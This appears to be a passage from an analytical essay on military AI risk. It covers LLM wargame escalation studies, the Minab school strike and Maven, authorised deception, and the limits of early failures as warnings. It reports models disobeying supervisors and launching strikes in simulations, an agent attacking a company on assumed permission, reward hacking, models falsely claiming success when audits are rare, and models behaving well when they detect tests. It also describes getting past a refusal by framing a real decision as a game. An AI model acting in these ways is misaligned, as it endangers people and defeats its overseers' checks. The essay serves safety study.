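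Part of the gap between the two results may reflect the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. A chance of about 9% per choice would produce Payne's 95%. Choices in a real crisis aren't independent, but a small chance of disaster in each one can still add up quickly.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

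#### What the games can't show

Panda and Reddie object that such games provide data about language models in highly stylised settings, and little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, because a model that learned from published writing on nuclear strategy would naturally escalate. That writing covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies.

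The design of the games may also have caused some of the behaviour. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so a model that acted erratically in that role may have been following instructions. The rules also let a model win with a knockout nuclear strike, much as a dogfight score can leave out the harm from a collision.

Presenting a decision as a game can change what a model will do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model might therefore refuse to launch in a military system even if it launches in a game. But an officer might get around that refusal by presenting the real decision as a game.

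*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found in a different kind of game that presenting the same rules in a different but equivalent way could change a model's later actions. It warns against using moves in the game to judge whether a model is suitable for autonomous deployment. The same caution applies to all of these results. They can't predict how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, because that system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and people would decide what to do with its advice. But they give good reason not to trust a model just because it was restrained in one set of tests.

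Agents may also disobey commands. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes.

### Authorised deception and force

Language-model developers have largely tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS argues that these goals fit military work poorly. An intelligence assistant has to withhold information from people without the right clearance, an operation may depend on deceiving the enemy, and a weapon is supposed to cause harm. A model would be useless for much of this work if it always told the truth and never hurt anyone, but it would endanger its own side if it lied and attacked freely.

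The military therefore needs a model that deceives and uses force only with permission. CNAS compares this with what armed forces already demand of people, who may lie to an enemy but not to their commander. Developers have begun to write specifications that rank the sources a model should obey and limit what each can authorise. But a model still has to judge whether it has permission, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because it assumed it had permission.

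Research on reward hacking suggests that a model can learn to do something normally wrong without behaving worse in general if it is told during training that the behaviour is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers could try to keep authorised deception from spreading in the same way, by telling a model in each military exercise that it may deceive the simulated enemy but not its operator. Nobody knows yet whether permission works as well for deception as it does for cheating on coding tests.

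Giving general permission in advance seems much less reliable. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than in any run without the documents. They suspect that the training strengthened the connection between reward hacking and misalignment that the documents were meant to break. A military that taught its models a doctrine of justified deception might get a similar result.

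CNAS also worries that models could learn to misbehave from fiction in their training text in which military AI turns against its operators. Some evidence suggests that examples of misbehaving AI in training text contribute to misbehaviour, but CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research into whether a military setting makes misbehaviour more likely.

This argument concerns the language models that militaries are adopting for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. It does not apply to a small dogfighting network, because a feint in a dogfight is just a manoeuvre and the network has no general tendency towards honesty that learning to feint could weaken.

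### The school in Minab

Not every disaster involving military AI is an alignment failure. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, while Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. The US military used Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, in the campaign.

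Investigators could find three different kinds of fault, each with its own remedy:

- **Bad intelligence.** The system and the people using it worked from false information about the site. The remedy is better information.
- **Over-reliance.** People accepted the system's suggestion without checks that would have caught the error. The remedy is more time, more staff or stricter rules for review.
- **Misalignment.** The system had learned to pursue something other than finding lawful military targets. For example, if its training rewarded suggestions that officers approved, it might have learned to leave out evidence that would make them hesitate. Updating the information would not remove this fault.

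The evidence for bad intelligence is strong. KEYT reported that the military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, at least partly because of outdated information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared them with older pictures. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

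Accounts conflict on AI's role in the Minab school strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that they suspected a common human mistake. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes, including over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

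These accounts are partly compatible, because over-reliance makes bad intelligence more deadly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House statement that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Suppose one in 200 targets on a list that size came from an out-of-date record, making 65 of them mistakes. Reviewers who caught nine in ten of these would let six or seven through. If they trusted the software and caught only half, they would let through about 32, even though the software was no worse.

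There is no public evidence of misalignment in the Minab case. Investigators could test for it by running Maven again with correct information about the school. If Maven no longer recommended the site, bad intelligence would be enough to explain the original recommendation. If it still did, they would have to find out whether it had misunderstood the information or learned the wrong goal. Maven isn't known to have learned targeting in simulation, so the case is weak evidence about whether simulation-trained agents will reach real use first in combat.

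### Whether early failures are useful warnings

A clear score makes some failures easy to notice and reproduce. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can rerun the ring attack and count the losses. Anthropic could rerun its cyber incidents from a chosen moment, change one fact and measure the effect. Being able to repeat incidents this way makes cyber exercises very useful for studying alignment. Flattery is harder to test for because people disagree about where politeness ends, and OpenAI's tests before release missed it.

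Combat is a much worse source of evidence about early failures, partly because of secrecy. KEYT reported that an independent investigation of the Minab strike reached US Central Command in April. In July, lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and in late October the inquiry was still unpublished. Anthropic, by contrast, published a detailed assessment of its cyber incidents within about two months of first disclosing them. But it did so voluntarily, and a company can also decide not to publish.

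In combat, officials can also blame the enemy for a failure, as President Trump tried to do with Iran after the strike on the school (Gizmodo, *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*). Even honest investigators may struggle to tell an agent's failure from enemy action. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may have learned the wrong goal, or the enemy may have jammed its sensors or disguised the vehicle. On a test range with no enemy, investigators can rule out jamming and disguise.

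Developers may be tempted to repair only the failure that people noticed. KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, but new adversaries soon found variations. With language models, a repair can also hide the remaining failure. CNAS reports that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, standard safety training made models appear aligned on prompts like those in the training but left them misaligned on other tasks. CNAS also warns buyers against simply penalising models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, because developers may then train the models to hide the reasoning.

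IBM Research describes a game that shows how weak checking can teach dishonesty. Models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success even when they were wrong. If a false claim earns 1 point when unchecked and loses 4 when checked, and admitting a mistake earns nothing, lying scores better on average whenever auditors check fewer than one answer in five. The models also improved at their real tasks while learning such exploits, so a developer who looked only at performance might have seen nothing wrong.

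Early failures by small networks may also be a poor guide to later ones by language models, which may behave well when they detect signs of a test. CNAS notes that in some tests of misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more. Fewer visible failures could therefore mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at recognising tests.

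CNAS recommends that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers so they can use one model to check another. This should help with flaws that come from a single developer's training. It would help less if the models had learned from each other, since IBM Research reports that a model trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheats more.
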